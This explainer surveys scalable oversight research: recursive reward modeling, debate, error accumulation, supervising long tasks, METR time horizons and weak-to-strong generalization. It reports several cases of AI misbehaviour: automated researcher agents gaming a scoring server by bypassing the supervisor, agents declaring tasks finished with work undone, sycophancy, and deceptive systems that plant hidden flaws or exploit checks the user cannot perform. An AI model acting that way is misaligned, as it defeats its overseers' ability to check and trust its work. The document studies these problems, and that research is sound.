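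Insisting on explanations also has a drawback, which Leike's 2022 essay illustrates with an agent whose code relies on some large number being prime. The agent has a reliable "intuition" that the number is prime but no evidence. An assistant can point out the lack of evidence, and the user then has to throw the code away, even if the agent was right. Leike thinks this drawback may be acceptable if the goal is to automate AI alignment research, because the system doing that research wouldn't have to compete in a market.

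Debate has an advantage on these questions because the theorems about its power concern yes-or-no questions. If Alice says the towns have no round trip, Bob can refute her by naming one, and the judge only has to check his trip. If he can't, she wins without explaining anything, so the judge is relying on Bob to find a trip whenever there is one.

In his 2024 talk, Leike defined the supervision problem as yes-or-no classification, for example judging whether a piece of alignment research is any good. An assistant that gave only such verdicts would be no easier to supervise than the researcher it was judging. For the recursion to work, assistants have to give the user findings that the user can check, such as a faulty step in an argument.

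### The induction and its two further premises

Leike and colleagues suggest that one could argue by induction that every agent in the chain does what the user intends. The user can judge A₁'s work alone, so training makes A₁ do what the user intends. If Aₖ₋₁ does what the user intends, then the user can judge Aₖ with its help, so training makes Aₖ do what the user intends too. Besides Assumption 2, this second step requires that Aₖ₋₁'s task be simpler and narrower than Aₖ's, and that errors not accumulate along the chain.

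Leike defended the first of these premises in Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He argued that if evaluation is easier than production, helping with evaluation is easier too, especially as the assistant works with a person. But in his 2023 talk, he said that an assistant may have to write an elaborate test to prove that a bug exists, and the user may need another assistant to find mistakes in the test. His answer is to arrange the work so that no evaluation depends, directly or indirectly, on itself. The tasks must also get simpler quickly enough that, after a manageable number of steps, the user can judge one alone.

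Together, the assistants have to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the novel's ending makes sense, training does nothing to ensure that it does. Leike and colleagues propose that one agent suggest how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the division leaves out. Finding these omissions may be the hardest job in the scheme. *Reflections on the feasibility of scalable oversight* objects that noticing a missing criterion can take more understanding than meeting the existing ones.

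Leike and colleagues leave error accumulation as an open question. Suppose that each agent comes out right 95% of the time if the assistant below it is right, and never if that assistant is bad. After five levels, the top agent has a 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, chance of being right. The table compares this with two kinds of correction. In the first, three assistants at each level make mistakes independently and the majority decides. In the second, each level has a single assistant, but an agent trained with a bad one still comes out right 80% of the time, perhaps because the user notices the bad advice.

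| Number of levels | No correction | Majority of three independent assistants | 80% recovery from a bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 99.3% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 97.8% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 81.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 96.4% | 94.1% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 69.5% | 94.1% |

Voting gives the best result at five levels, but it only slows the decline. Recovery stops the decline because gains from repairing old mistakes eventually balance losses from new ones. The induction needs something like recovery if the chain is long. For a chain of two or three levels, either kind of correction would be enough, and the induction might work without any correction.

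These percentages are invented. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated success rates from games in which one language model tries to catch another misbehaving, and they also multiplied the rates of successive steps. When the final system was 400 points above the first overseer on a chess-style rating scale, the estimated success rate for the whole chain was between 9.4% and 51.7%, depending on the game, even with the best number of steps.

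Voting helps only if the assistants make different mistakes. If all three have the same blind spot, the percentages in the second column fall back to those in the first. Copies of one model, or models trained on the same feedback, could easily share a blind spot. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the independence of evidence among its research problems. Recovery has a similar weakness, because users can't repair errors they don't notice. In his interview with Leike, Filan worried that users might accidentally train an assistant to write criticisms that merely sound good, then use it to train another that is even better at this. Leike called the concern valid and important, and proposed measuring the problem by deliberately training a deceptive model and testing whether the assisted evaluators catch it.

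Models might also make mistakes deliberately. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, contrasts recursive reward modeling with a scheme in which each model learns to imitate a person who can consult earlier models. In the ideal limit, that scheme amounts to a huge tree of people consulting one another, whereas the tree for recursive reward modeling also contains trained models. Hubinger considers it a very open question whether this second tree would do what the user wants, because its behavior is hard to picture clearly and some of its models might be deceptive.

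### Leike's case that evaluation is easier

Leike's 2022 essay treats the advantage of evaluation over production as a very general principle. His first example is the NP problems. He then turns to sports and games, where the audience can tell who is winning although hardly anyone in it could play as well. But people design games to be easy to score, and those that are hard to follow don't attract an audience. Jobs are a better example because most weren't designed for spectators. A company can't spend as long evaluating its employees as they spend working, so its promotions and dismissals can be better than random only if evaluating work takes less time than doing it. Leike admits that the evaluation could still be fairly inaccurate.

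Leike's most detailed evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had two committees review some of the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take 12 hours in total. Yet the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, about as often as people who rate AI outputs for OpenAI agree with one another. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so much of the agreement could be chance. The committees could also agree and both be wrong. The experiment does show that reviewers can learn something about a paper in far less time than it took to write, but an error rate anywhere near the committees' 23% disagreement rate would be a serious problem at every level of a recursive scheme.

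The task Leike most wants to supervise is alignment research. He argues that if it were no easier to evaluate than to produce, people would be in trouble even without AI, because someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find the solution independently. This is a good reason to expect that research is at least somewhat easier to evaluate than to produce when it is written by people who want others to understand it.

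Leike is more cautious about work that an AI system has designed to deceive its evaluators. For example, a malicious system could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and an evaluator who didn't know this was possible would miss it. He also wonders whether code is still easier to evaluate than to write if the evaluator can't safely run it, since rewriting it from scratch might be quicker than finding a hidden flaw. Cryptography deliberately makes some things harder to evaluate than to produce. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog.

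Leike's 2023 talk sorts tasks by how much help people need to judge them. People can reliably judge level-one tasks alone. For level-two tasks, they need an assistant trained only on level-one tasks. An example is checking a large program whose bugs people can confirm once an assistant has pointed them out. For level-three tasks, they need a level-two assistant, whose work they can't judge unaided. Leike agreed with an audience member that reaching level two would already achieve a lot. It would cover all alignment research whose flaws people could recognise when shown them. His 2022 essay likewise says that recursive reward modeling won't scale indefinitely and only has to scale far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research. Errors also have less room to accumulate in a short chain of assistants.

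To use the levels safely, the user has to know which level a task is on. Leike calls this one of the core difficulties and offers no solution. An AI system may recognise the level better than the user does. If it detects that a task is at level four and the user can check only up to level three, it can do anything without the user catching it.

### Debate and weak-to-strong generalization

Leike's essay says that the advantage of evaluation over generation underlies recursive reward modeling "and to some extent debate". Debate can do without this advantage (Assumption 2) for the original answer, but needs it for refutations, which must be easy to check once someone has found them. When an answer is much easier to check alone than to produce, as with the factors of a number, debate is unnecessary. When checking is as hard as producing, as with a count of primes, debate can still work because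 the judge checks only the last disputed step. Debate can work even when checking is harder than producing. For example, if a false paragraph takes a minute to write and an afternoon to refute, Bob can spend the afternoon and show the judge the one sentence that settles the matter.

Debate also needs an opponent who finds them. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which gives an earlier version of the ranking in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, notes that debate covers a smaller class of problems if the judge has to be able to verify the answer and can't count on optimal play. Much of what debate can in theory solve beyond ordinary checking therefore depends on the debaters' skill.

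Weak-to-strong generalization has no assistant and no opponent, so a verification gap can help only by improving the supervisor's labels. People who can't factor a large number can still label proposed factors correctly, and ordinary training on those labels is then enough. If checking is no easier than producing an answer, their labels on the hardest cases may be little better than guesses, and success depends on what the strong model already knows. The method's central claim can hold in either case, and the argument for it doesn't rely on the gap.

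In his 2022 essay, Leike warned against relying mainly on generalization. Without evaluation, he wrote, developers would be "flying blind", since they couldn't tell when generalization had stopped working. By 2024 he presented it as a second approach alongside AI-assisted evaluation, and reported mixed results from OpenAI's experiments. Strong models did much better than their weak supervisors on a range of language tasks, but only slightly better in reward modeling, where a model predicts which of two outputs people prefer. Reward modeling is itself a form of evaluation, so the method did poorly at the task it would have to take over once people can no longer check the work.

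## Hard because the work is long or its results come late

Developers train reward models because people don't have time to rate every output. "Scalable oversight" originally referred to that shortage of time.

### An objective too expensive to check often

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a designer who knows the right objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, but can't evaluate it often. In its example, the designer of an office-cleaning robot wants to maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can satisfy that signal by hiding the mess under a rug.

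Amodei and colleagues mainly propose semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes, although its performance counts in all of them. The agent has to learn which easily obtained signals predict the judgement that is harder to obtain, and under what conditions. In one version, it also chooses which episodes people should judge. As a first experiment, they suggest giving rewards in a random 10% of episodes and measuring whether the agent learns almost as quickly as it would with rewards in every episode.

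The supervisor in this account is competent but busy. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates these two difficulties. It classes mistakes due to limited time, attention or care as tractable, but classes the problem that people can misjudge hard examples "even given perfect information and extended time" as fundamental. This suggests that one could tell which problem a supervisor has by allowing a week instead of an hour and seeing whether the verdicts become reliable.

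Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) supposes that people, with AI help, can determine whether any action is acceptable. Even then, checking every action of a very powerful model would be too expensive. Checking a sample would probably be enough to prevent harm in the average case, but could miss rare failures. The usual answer is to have a cheaper AI judge check the rest, although it will be less accurate, and typically weaker than the system it oversees.

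Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 hours of rating. That is enough for 20,000 checks of three minutes each, the time Wen and colleagues gave their readers, or 250 checks of four hours each. If the agent does something harmful in one of every 1,000 episodes, 250 random checks have only a 22% chance of including a harmful episode. The 20,000 short checks would include about 20 harmful episodes, but a hurried rater might approve all of them.

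### Work, reading and waiting

The three kinds of horizon call for different remedies. The time it takes to do the work matters least to a supervisor, since work that takes a long time can still be easy to check, as the factors of RSA-896 would be. Long work slows down training, because an agent that needs a month per attempt gives people only one result a month to grade. But developers can run many copies of the agent at once.

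More readers can shorten the reading time. The month-long payment log would occupy one clerk for 180 days, or 180 clerks for one day. Splitting the log works only if clerks can judge each page on its own. If a payment is on page 31,207 and its approval is on page 212, somebody has to connect the two.

Extra staff do nothing about the delay before results appear, as with the new gene in an ecosystem.

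### Turning one long task into many short ones

Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification in 2018 as a way to train a model on questions that would take a person too long to answer. The person splits the question into smaller ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer in a single step, so that it can help with harder questions in the next round.

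Suppose a person spends 15 minutes on each question and may put ten smaller questions to the model. In the first round, the person answers simple questions alone and the model learns to do the same. In the second, each answer draws on the person's own 15 minutes and on ten model answers, each standing in for another 15 minutes of a person's thought. In the ideal case, an answer in the fifth round reflects 11,111 of these 15-minute periods, or about 2,800 hours, although nobody has spent more than 15 minutes on any question.

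The ideal case assumes that people can split the question in this way. The research organisation Ought studied this assumption under the name *factored cognition*, the idea that many people (or models) can solve a large problem by each working briefly on a small part without seeing the whole. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), most proposals for scalable oversight, not just amplification, rely on decomposition, whether or not they mention it.

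### Summarizing books without reading them

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tested decomposition on a task that requires a lot of reading but is otherwise fairly ordinary. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels, averaging more than 100,000 words. The models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,500 words.

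A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. Each summary was meant to be five to ten times shorter than the text it covered. At seven times shorter, 100,000 words shrink to about 14,300, then 2,040, then 290. The model's input also included summaries of earlier parts of the book so that it could follow the story.

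People supervised each step separately. They first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, which was about three times as fast as writing them. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. At the upper levels that text was itself a set of summaries, so they did not need to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same data from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

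Evaluating the method still required people to read the books. The team took the 40 most popular books of 2020 and paid two people to read each one, write a summary and rate the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15% received a 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. The model's summaries contained many of the important events but often read like a list.

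Summaries of whole books were rated lower than those from any single step, because errors from every level ended up in the final summary. The people supervising the upper levels could not catch these errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Someone judging a summary of the summaries would have seen a proposal and had no reason to doubt it. Keeping the intermediate summaries lets a reader trace such a claim back to the original passage, but the reader must first suspect an error.

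A reader who sees only parts of a text also misses some information. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, and resentment between two characters may build through details too small to include in any chapter summary. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model could learn where to divide a text instead of using fixed cuts, but they doubt this would solve every such case.

Current models can read an entire novel at once, so they no longer need it cut into pieces. The supervisor's time is still limited, and the experiment is encouraging on that problem because it saved a great deal of reading, though it measurably reduced quality.

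### Measuring tasks by human time

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the *time horizon* as a measure of what AI can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Length means the time a skilled person needs for the task, and an AI agent may take much more or less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are several times as fast as people on the tasks the agents complete.

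METR times most of its tasks by paying professionals, who average about five years' relevant experience, to attempt them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. METR then fits a curve to each model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The professionals are new to each task, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire and may take less for someone who knows the project.

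This method faces the same shortage that Amodei and colleagues described, because timing long tasks means paying people to do them. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. By May it had warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Its newest results, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), draw on an expanded set with much longer tasks.

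The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as one of them and reports that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. METR had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

METR's horizons measure how hard a task is to do, so a horizon of a week doesn't mean that people need a week to check the result. METR mostly chooses tasks with clear criteria that software can score, so its horizons could keep growing without any of the tasks becoming harder to supervise.

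METR also excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and treats a search through ten million words the same way, since many people could share the work. By this standard, the payment audit is not a long task. The usual example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The work of doing the tasks behind METR's trend is therefore hard to divide among people. The work of evaluating them may still be easy to divide, since a test can show whether the system now works without retracing the week of repairs.

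### Does time track difficulty?

Longer tasks are generally harder for AI, but tasks of similar length can differ enormously in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The relationship between human time and difficulty for AI also varies with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without the usual assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Between two and 30 minutes, extra human time made tasks hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, the assumption was close to correct. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty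 for a model than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports agents' success rates on tasks from the company's own researchers, by length and type. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

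The gap between these two types of work is 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two lengths. That suggests type matters more than length, but the two types may also differ in length, and the figures don't separate the effects. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise since March may not be purely a rise in ability.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) presents a benchmark that covers a wider range of computer work, such as filing expense claims, editing video and booking travel. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The table shows how often two models from that period completed a task in full.

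| Time a skilled person needs | Number of tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The agents succeeded less often on longer tasks, but some short tasks were hard for them too. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, 44.4% were hard, meaning that five models averaged less than 30% of the available credit, and 11.1% were easy. These percentages fit a group of only nine tasks, with four hard and one easy. Still, there are plausible reasons for the difficulty. For example, a person can easily close a moving pop-up, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be.

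A supervisor could easily catch that failure, because the pop-up is still visibly open. Stopping early is a worse problem for oversight. In 83% of GPT-5.5's attempts and 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's, the agent stopped or declared itself finished with important work undone, questions unresolved or too little checking done. A supervisor who reads only the closing message will miss much of this. The benchmark instead runs an average of 27 checks per task on the final state of the computer, most of which ordinary code can do. Checking an attempt then takes little effort, but two people first had to complete each task from start to finish to make sure the checks were sound.

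METR's latest tests included work whose difficulty has little to do with length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time a task takes people is a reasonable guide to its difficulty within one kind of work, such as self-contained programming, but a poor one for comparing different kinds.

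### The three proposals on long tasks

Debate is well suited to work that takes a long time to read. Results on query complexity show that, in theory, the judge needs to read only a tiny part of a debate. If Alice says the payment log is clean, Bob can dispute this by pointing to page 31,207, and the judge reads that page. The debaters still have to read all 43,200 pages, but running them costs little.

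Whether resentment grows over a novel is harder to debate this way. Each scene may fit both sides' accounts, so a judge who reads only one scene can't settle the dispute. Alice could say how much each chapter contributes and let Bob challenge a chapter, as in the prime-counting game, but readers have no agreed unit for measuring resentment. Debate shortens the reading when the judge can settle the dispute by checking something in one place.

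The evidence for recursive reward modeling is more direct. Wu and colleagues consider their method a form of it if the lower-level summaries are meant to help a person evaluate the higher-level ones. The central claim holds when "hard" means long to read, provided that people can judge the parts separately and the summaries still show what matters about the whole. The misread dance shows that the second condition can fail. An assistant trained to look for contradictions between a summary and the full text might have caught the error, but somebody would then have to check the assistant's work too.

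Neither method can reveal an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Debaters, like assistants, can only make predictions about the new gene, and the judge can't see the deciding evidence, as with the coin in Irving and colleagues' example. The delay doesn't matter if the outcome can be calculated from facts already available, such as the date of an eclipse, because debaters can dispute the calculation step by step today. An ecosystem is too noisy and too poorly understood for such a calculation.

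Developers could avoid the delay by training on old cases. They could ask a model to assess research proposals from 20 years ago and reward it according to how the proposals turned out. The model would have to make its assessments without knowing the results, which is difficult to arrange if it has read about them in training. People would also have to trust that what predicted success then still does, and adding debaters or assistants doesn't remove this reliance on generalization.

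Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong generalization with supervisors that lacked ability, and didn't vary the length of the task or the time available to judge it. So their results don't show whether a strong model can avoid copying the mistakes of a supervisor who has the ability but not the time. Such a supervisor's mistakes are unlikely to be random. Someone who reads only the opening pages will approve every report whose flaws come later, and a model trained on those verdicts may learn that late flaws don't matter.

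The book experiment provides limited evidence about length. Wu and colleagues found that models trained only on the first branch of the tree, which covers the 10 to 13 opening passages and one summary of them, did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level. But the people supervising that branch could judge it properly, and every step in the tree is the same kind of task, so the result shows generalization from short to long tasks under a competent supervisor.

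Researchers could run a simple, direct test by showing a supervisor model only the first 500 words of documents that run to 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 words, then using its labels to train a stronger model that sees each document in full. If the stronger model recovered as much of the missing performance on the longest documents as on the shortest, the method's claim would hold for tasks that are hard because of reading time.

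When a task's results come late, weak-to-strong generalization depends on the strong model already being able to predict them. A model trained on a century of ecology research may be able to do this, but its supervisor could not confirm the prediction until the effects appeared, and waiting for some outcomes would be unsafe.

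## Hard for this supervisor: the case for weak-to-strong generalization

A layperson who marks answers to graduate chemistry questions will mark many of them incorrectly, however long they spend on each one. Debate and recursive reward modeling try to make the marks more accurate. Weak-to-strong generalization instead trains the model on the flawed marks and relies on it to do better than its supervisor, since it may understand chemistry better than the layperson does.

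### Measuring how much of the gap a student closes

Nobody has an answer key for tasks beyond human ability, so Burns and colleagues used tasks with known answers. A small language model stood in for the human supervisor and a large one for the more capable AI. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, making some mistakes. They then trained the large model, the "student", on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score, which they call the strong ceiling, measures how well the large model can do under ideal supervision.

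The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

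PGR doesn't measure how often the student is wrong. The student in this example still gets a quarter of the answers wrong, and a student with 61% accuracy would also score 0.5 if its supervisor were at 60% and the ceiling were 62%. The strong model's starting accuracy also matters, because, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, a strong model may far outperform a weak supervisor before any training.

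Figures from *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) show how much this can matter. On a set of multiple-choice tests, the supervisor scored 52.6%. The largest student scored 79.4% before training and 87.0% after training on correct answers. By Burns and colleagues' formula, the untrained student would already have a PGR of 0.78, although the supervisor had taught it nothing. Both these later papers measure progress from the untrained student instead.

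### The student has to know already

Burns and colleagues expect the strong model to have learned the relevant concepts during pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. Here, a model knows something if a modest amount of further training, or a well-chosen prompt, is enough to make it give the right answer.

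Flawed labels are more likely to draw out this knowledge when no other simple rule fits them better. Suppose a supervisor compares 1,000 pairs of answers and picks the better one 600 times. If the 400 mistakes are random, no simple rule predicts them, so for a student that already recognises good answers, "pick the better answer" fits the labels as well as any other simple rule. But if the supervisor always picked the longer answer, "pick the longer answer" fits all 1,000 labels. Both supervisors are wrong 40% of the time, but the student is much more likely to learn the second one's mistakes.

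In weak-to-strong generalization, difficulty therefore means the supervisor's error rate and the pattern of its errors. The time or number of computing steps a task takes matters only if it changes one of these or puts the answer beyond the student's knowledge.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to a factor of ten million. On 22 language tasks in areas such as ethics, sentiment and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. Median recovery was lower, about 25%, when the smallest model supervised the largest.

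Adding an auxiliary confidence loss to the training objective raised that 25% to nearly 80%. This loss rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, including those that contradict the supervisor. If the student leans towards "yes" and the label is "no", ordinary training pushes it towards "no", while the added loss pushes it towards "yes". This helps when the student's initial predictions are usually right. It would also reinforce confident mistakes, and it slightly reduced performance when the student was only a little stronger than the supervisor.

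Another test on the language tasks supports the idea that the model already had the knowledge. The team trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to pick out the correct answers. A probe was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model was trained on the weak labels, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on correct answers. So training on the weak labels made the correct answers easier to identify from the model's activations, even though some of those labels were wrong.

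The second task was to find the best move in chess puzzles. Students recovered more than 40% of the gap when they were only slightly stronger than their supervisors, but almost none of it with the weakest supervisors. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share. This suggested bootstrapping, in which the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, that model labels data for a larger one, and so on. Using two intermediate models substantially improved recovery on chess. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on the third task, reward modeling.

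In reward modeling, plain training recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when student and supervisor were fairly close in size. Letting the student first read the chatbot conversations it would have to judge, without any preference labels, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Recovery reached 30% to 40% when the team also stopped training at the best point, but finding that point required the correct labels, so a real supervisor couldn't do the same.

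### Why more training can make things worse

Stopping early helped because students gradually learned to copy their supervisors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that fits the supervisor's labels perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

A student can correct its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. If the supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, a student that answers 75% correctly must disagree with it on at least 15 of every 100 questions, and on more if some of its disagreements are mistakes. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a more general limit for models that output probabilities. The student's error can be lower than the supervisor's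 by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement, and ordinary training is designed to reduce that disagreement.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors in the 2023 experiments, but Burns and colleagues concede that this may not carry over to human supervisors, and they name it as one of two important disanalogies. Their students had not been trained to imitate small language models, whereas future models will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. For such a model, saying what the supervisor would say may be the easiest pattern to learn.

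The second disanalogy is that GPT-4 had probably seen people discuss many of the test questions, or similar ones, during pretraining, while a superhuman model's most useful knowledge may never have appeared in human text and may be harder to draw out. In one small counterexample from computer vision, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a much better vision model that had learned from unlabelled images. The student did considerably better than AlexNet, although it had never seen a classification label before. Still, both disanalogies may make the results better than they would be if people were supervising superhuman models.

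### When the errors follow a pattern

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses sycophancy as an example of an error that students tend to pick up. Human raters often reward flattery, and "agree with the user" is a simple rule that explains many of their ratings. The paper proposes training the model with an explicit description of the evaluator, including its flaws, and then describing an ideal evaluator when the model is in use. This is meant to get the model to attribute the flattery to the flawed evaluator and drop it. The method depends on someone being able to describe the flaws.

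In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove in a simplified setting that a supervisor's error rate doesn't determine how good its student will be. The student is a linear model, which can reproduce some kinds of error and filters out the rest. In one pair of cases, the supervisors both have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 in one case, because it can't represent the supervisors' largest error, and 6 in the other, because it can. A less accurate supervisor may therefore be the better choice if the student can't learn the kinds of mistakes it makes.

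The same paper gives a more worrying example, in which two situations have the same inputs and supervisor labels, so they look identical to anyone without correct answers. In one situation, the first supervisor's student has an error 3 points lower than the supervisor's, and in the other, 1 point higher. No amount of unlabelled data can show which situation one is in. A modest number of correct labels can, but people lack those on tasks beyond their expertise. The proof doesn't cover the full training of a language model, but it gives a concrete reason to distrust any claim that weak-to-strong training has worked on a task nobody can check.

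Unfamiliar material can also produce patterned errors. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compare this to a radiologist who misreads scans from a new machine. In their experiment, a supervisor trained on ordinary photographs labeled images with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its supervisor, so PGR was negative.

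Their remedy uses several supervisors. The student first trains on examples where all of them agree, then learns how much weight to give each one as training continues. In most cases it ended up giving the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without being told which one that was. This works because the supervisors make different mistakes. Li and Cai point out that comparing supervisors can't expose an error they all share, and human experts who learned from the same textbooks may share many errors.

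### Nine automated researchers and one production model

By far the highest recovery on preference data came from AI systems doing the research themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days, or 800 hours in total, looking for better ways to train a strong model on a weak one's labels, at a cost of about $18,000. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the main task was again to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The Claude agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods.

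*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes several of the methods, which rely heavily on what the student already knows. One method that scored 0.93 searches the student's activations for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones, without using any labels. The supervisor's labels are then needed to identify which end of the direction means "better". They also help to choose the examples for later training.

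The agents' best method transferred well to judging mathematical answers, with a PGR of 0.94, but less well to judging code, with a PGR of 0.47. A second method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code, where it relied on the student's own first guesses, which were poor.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The method starts from the student's own prediction and adjusts it based on the supervisor's label and how reliable the supervisor seems on that kind of example. The gain was half a point, well within the noise. In its announcement, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78.

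A calculation shows how this can fail. Suppose the supervisor prefers reply B and is right 60% of the time on such examples. If the student is 70% confident in reply A, the odds for A are 70/30 × 40/60, or about 1.56 to 1. That is a probability of 61%, so the label is corrected to A. If the student is only 52% confident in A, the probability drops to 42% and the supervisor's label stands. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that Sonnet 4's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they elicited those preferences too crudely, by having the model choose A or B in a single token with no reasoning first. Sonnet 4 may well have had the relevant knowledge, but the method could not use it without a better way to elicit it.

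Unlike a real supervisor, the agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct answers and returned a PGR score. They never saw the answers, but the scores guided their search. Some of their entries ignored the supervisor. One relied on the fact that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and another ran the code it was supposed to judge. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. The transfer to mathematics suggests that the best method works beyond one dataset, but the score of 0.97 measures how well a search can do when its attempts are scored against the correct answers.

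### Labelling only what the supervisor can judge

A supervisor can also avoid passing on errors by withholding the labels most likely to be wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each of its labels is correct. The student then learns only from the labels predicted to be most reliable. On the multiple-choice tests, the largest student scored 87.1% this way, compared with 87.0% after training on correct answers.

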